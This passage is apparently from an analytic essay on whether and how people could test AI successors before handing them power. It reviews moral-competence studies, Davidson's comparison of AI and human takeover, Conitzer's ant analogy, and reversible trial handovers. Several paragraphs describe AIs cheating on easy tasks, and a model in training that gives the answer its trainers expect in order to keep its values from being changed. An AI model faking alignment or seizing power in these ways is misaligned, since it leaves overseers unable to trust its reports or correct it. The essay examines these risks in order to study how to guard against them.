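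Mistakes could also accumulate as the ladder gets longer. If each generation has a 5% chance of approving a serious flaw that all later generations inherit, the chance of getting through ten generations without one is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. Bentham's Bulldog admits that the ladder might never converge on the truth, because an ideal Kantian and an ideal utilitarian might be equally good philosophers.

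### Predictions and agreement among AIs

A successor could build a track record, as weather forecasters do, by predicting people's future moral opinions. For example, it might predict what 1,000 volunteers will think about factory farming after a year of reading and debate, with the prediction sealed until the year is over. Bentham's Bulldog notes that we can check claims about what we would care about in other circumstances, so AIs should find moral truth easier to discover if it depends on our attitudes.

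This test is most useful to people who think a good successor is one they would accept after idealised reflection. Even for them, a year of reading is a poor substitute for such reflection. For moral realists, the test is also flawed because people may come to accept something false. For example, if a government drugged the water to make everyone love obedience, an AI might correctly predict that they would love it, but that wouldn't make obedience good.

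The AI could also affect the result by taking part in the debate. In *Building AIs that do human-like philosophy*, Carlsmith imagines an AI that wants to avoid manipulating someone and knows that the person will give opposite answers to a question depending on how it asks. It can't settle the matter just by asking, because it first has to decide which way of asking is fair. Carlsmith thinks AIs will need to extend our idea of manipulation to cases like this in ways we would endorse, although we don't understand the idea well ourselves.

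Agreement among several AIs might be more reassuring than one AI's answer. In his handoff essay, Bentham's Bulldog suggests that governments could require the leading models from different companies to agree on a plan before giving them power. Independent investigators would check for collusion. He mainly wants to stop any one company from imposing its values, but in the sequel he also treats agreement among the models as evidence that they are right.

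This evidence is weaker if the models make the same mistakes. Suppose three AIs each answer 70% of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their mistakes are independent, all three will be right 34.3% of the time and all three will be wrong 2.7% of the time, so when they agree, they are right about 93% of the time. If they all learned the same mistakes from the same books, they will always agree but be right only 70% of the time.

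Models from different companies learn from much of the same human writing, so some of their agreement probably comes from that writing. Agreement between an AI trained on human writing and one that developed its moral views in some other way would be better evidence, but two such AIs are less likely to agree.

### What existing tests measure

The best-known early tests measured whether people liked what AIs said. In *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, Aharoni and colleagues (2024) asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by humans and by GPT-4, without telling them which were which. The participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every measure, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. When then asked to identify the author, they answered correctly more often than chance.

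Dillion and colleagues (2025) used a tougher comparison in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*. They asked 900 Americans to assess advice on 50 dilemmas sent to The Ethicist, a *New York Times* column by the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah. The participants rated GPT-4o's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than Appiah's.

Both studies used the opinions of ordinary Americans as the standard. They are good evidence that people approve of AI advice, but approval can't show whether GPT-4o was wiser than Appiah or only more agreeable. An adviser who told people uncomfortable truths might be rated lower.

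More recently, researchers have tried to separate moral competence from the ability to give approved answers. Haas, Bridgers, Manzin and other researchers at Google DeepMind and several universities published a plan for doing this in *Nature* in 2026. They describe a "facsimile problem", in which a model may imitate moral reasoning without understanding it. According to UAB, where one of the co-authors works, this would matter if someone relied on a model to allocate organ transplants.

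Haas and colleagues want tests that would catch an imitator. One possible test concerns a man who donates sperm so that his son can have a child. The case superficially resembles incest, so a model that matches patterns might condemn it. A model that understands why people object to incest should see that those objections don't apply, though it might raise other concerns. Examiners would judge the answer by their own view of which considerations are relevant. Haas and colleagues also point out that moral traditions differ, so anyone testing a model for worldwide use has to decide which range of answers to accept.

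*Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2025, revised March 2026) shows how much a test's design can affect its result. The paper compared six language models with ordinary people and professional philosophers. On the short moral stories that researchers usually use, the models generally did better than the ordinary people. In a second experiment, which hid the morally important details among irrelevant ones, several models did significantly worse than people.

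The usual test stories include little besides the morally relevant facts, which makes those facts easy for a model to find. If a question mentions only a promise and a drowning child, it is clear what to think about. It is harder to notice one line in a 40-page tenancy file that says the tenant can't read. Newer models may well notice it, but someone still has to decide that the line matters before they can mark the answer, and other researchers might decide differently. MINT Lab's *Language Model Moral Competence* observes that existing tests define moral competence in different ways and so reach different conclusions about the same abilities.

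### Whether AIs are nicer than people

A model that gives good advice may still behave badly. Tom Davidson's case for preferring AI rule to human rule, in *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), depends on behaviour as well as opinions. He describes current AIs as humble, open-minded, cooperative and kind. He thinks they are like this because developers reward them in training "for appearing nice and helpful".

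The main weakness of the explanation lies in the word "appearing". If developers reward an AI for appearing nice, its appearing nice is weak evidence that it is nice, just as passing a test means little after training on it. Davidson acknowledges the risk that people will reward superhuman AIs for making their work look better than it is. He also expects developers to rely more on automated tasks that reward success. An AI trained this way might care mainly about efficiency and dislike anything that isn't strictly necessary for the job.

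Davidson compares humans who seize power with AIs that do, and he expects both to be worse than average. If an AI takes over, its training probably failed in some way, while a human who takes over is likely to be ruthless. He thinks the human might well be worse. People who choose a successor peacefully would select it with their own tests, so its values could be much better or worse than those of an AI that had seized power.

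People can test an AI's conduct more directly than by asking it for advice. Suppose testers give two AIs the same 1,000 tasks, all easy to cheat on, and one AI cheats on 10 while the other cheats on 500. The standard would be the ordinary human idea of cheating, which few people would dispute. The test would compare only the two AIs, so it wouldn't show whether people would have cheated more. But a gap that large would make it hard to generalize about how nice AIs are, and people would have to judge each candidate separately.

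Even an approved answer may be weak evidence of a model's values. A model in training might believe one answer is right but know that its trainers expect another, and give the expected answer so that training doesn't change its values. A grader who saw only the reply and compared it with the expected answer would wrongly conclude that the model agreed.

### The conditions for a handoff

Bentham's Bulldog's essay lists six conditions that AIs should meet before people hand them power, since he doesn't think seeming nice is enough. People would have to use their own judgement to check nearly all of the conditions.

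| Condition | What he would look for | What people would have to judge |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Alignment | Friendly behaviour in important situations where the AI could misbehave, or evidence about its motives from its internal workings | Which behaviour is friendly and which motives are acceptable |
| Philosophical aptitude | A real interest in moral truth, some views that people don't hold, and approval from professional philosophers | Whether an unfamiliar view is an insight or a mistake |
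| No lock-in | Willingness to change its values in response to new evidence | What counts as evidence about values |
| Coherence | Stable preferences that change only for good reasons | Which reasons are good |
| Intelligence | Enough ability for the decisions it will make | Very little, if the tasks have checkable answers |
| Testing | Good decisions when little is at stake, such as in running a company, then a period of advising people on more important ones | Which decisions were good |

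The conditions on lock-in and coherence could easily conflict, because an AI has to change its mind sometimes to meet the first but not too easily if it is to meet the second. To tell whether a change is healthy, examiners need to know whether the AI had a good reason for it. The company test is easier to mark if profit is the only measure, but Bentham's Bulldog himself worries about amoral AIs that care only about profit, so examiners would also have to judge how the company treated people.

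The AI's philosophical aptitude is especially important to his plan. He says that once people have enough assurance that the AI is good at philosophy, they could ask it whether something is objectively valuable or merely seems so to the AI. They would then have no separate check on its answer, so if they had wrongly certified its aptitude, they could end up accepting anything it said.

He is more confident about alignment, because he thinks in 500 years we will either know we have solved it or be dead. Survival would be good evidence that the AI didn't want to kill us, but much weaker evidence that it was making good use of distant galaxies.

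The conditions are still useful, because an AI that failed any of them would be a bad choice, and testing for them could expose many dishonest or unstable candidates. Passing would show that an AI had satisfied careful human examiners, which is a good reason to trust it with more than before, though not necessarily with everything.

### What ants could tell about humans

Bentham's Bulldog would hand most decisions to AIs only once the AIs were immensely more intelligent than us. By then, people might not understand what they were judging. Conitzer's *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?* explores this problem through imaginary memoirs by humans who serve ants. Conitzer assumes the humans do as they are told, and asks whether ants could give them sensible instructions.

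In one memoir, the humans get satisfaction from killing anteaters, so they breed them on huge farms, release them beside ant colonies and spear them. An ant inspector who counted dead anteaters would be delighted. She would not know the farms existed, and nobody could explain them to her.

Stricter rules also have drawbacks. In another memoir, the humans may do only things that ants can recognise, such as leading an infected ant away from its colony. They know how to fight a deadly fungus but aren't allowed to use an antifungal, so many colonies collapse. If people let a successor do only what they could understand, they might lose much of the benefit of having one.

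The final memoir describes a council that tries to work out what ants would want if they understood what humans understand. It decides that some ants would probably like to travel at close to the speed of light to watch other colonies develop faster. Conitzer doubts that there is any fact about what ants would want, because an ant that understood the choice would have to be a very different creature. An AI might have the same difficulty predicting what we would accept after enough reflection.

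Unlike ants, people can ask questions, spend decades studying the answers and use weaker AIs to help them. Conitzer considers whether superintelligent AI might be only somewhat beyond us, so that people could still contribute usefully to its decisions. He is sceptical, because he sees no reason to be confident that humans can understand everything important. His example is quantum physics, which people still find hard to grasp intuitively after a century.

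People can see that devices based on quantum physics work without understanding the physics. A patient can judge a knee operation by whether she can walk afterwards. People might therefore be able to judge a far more intelligent successor by how their own lives went, at least in ways they could notice. They would be much less able to judge what it did in places they couldn't see, or to beings they didn't understand.

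People would also struggle to judge a surprising moral claim. In a footnote, Conitzer asks whether we would accept it if the right thing to do were to let humanity gradually die out and to fill the universe with a particular kind of lizard. If a successor recommended this, its intelligence would be some reason to listen, but people might have no way to tell whether it had made a moral discovery or developed a fault.

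### Permanent and reversible handovers

The weaker the available tests, the more it matters whether people can undo a handover. Suppose a permanent handover to a good successor would improve the future by 10 units, and one to a bad successor would make it worse by 100. The handover is worth the risk only if the successor's chance of being good is above 100/110, or about 91%. A candidate with a 35% chance is far below that threshold.

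Now suppose people give the candidate one limited job for a year. They would gain 1 unit if it was good, and lose half a unit before dismissing it if it was bad. The trial is worth running if the candidate has more than a one in three chance of being good, so 35% is just enough.

This calculation assumes that people can always dismiss a bad successor. If they sometimes fail, and each failure costs 100 units, the chance they need rises quickly:

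| Arrangement | Average loss from a bad successor | Chance of a good one needed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Permanent handover | 100 | 91% |
| Trial that people can always end | 0.5 | 33% |
| Trial of a bad successor that they fail to end 1% of the time | About 1.5 | 60% |
| Trial of a bad successor that they fail to end 10% of the time | About 10.5 | 91% |

The numbers are invented, and people who think human rule is going badly would accept more risk. But the example shows why legal reversibility alone doesn't make a handover much safer. If people would fail to reverse this trial one time in ten, it requires as much confidence as the permanent handover.

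A trial also gives people more evidence. Suppose 95% of good candidates do well in the year-long job, compared with half of bad ones. If a candidate had a 35% chance of being good beforehand, doing well would raise that to about 50%. After several such successes, people might have reason to give it more important work. Bentham's Bulldog supports gradually handing over more as people become surer of an AI's alignment. Forethought's podcast discussed several forms of handoff with him, including an elected AI representative, whom voters could presumably remove at the next election.

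Carlsmith also thinks people should begin with AIs that follow instructions and don't go rogue. Those AIs could help people work out how to trust later ones with harder philosophical questions. He thinks people need to take the next few steps well, but don't need to know in advance where they will eventually lead.

A gradual handover can become permanent without anyone deciding that it should. If AIs run the courts and hospitals for 50 years, people may no longer know how to run them. To keep the handover reversible, people would have to keep training human judges and doctors, and sometimes let them do the work even when AIs could do it better. Bentham's Bulldog expects that even a slow handover will involve some distinct decisions, such as giving AIs control of the legal system. Those decisions would be natural points to stop and check.

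Some decisions can't be reversed, whatever the law says. If a successor sends probes to other galaxies at close to the speed of light, nobody can catch up with them. This is a problem for his proposed deal, in which humans keep the solar system and AIs decide what to do with the rest of the universe. The deal would put AIs in charge of the places where people couldn't notice and correct a mistake, and protect only the places where people could do so most easily.
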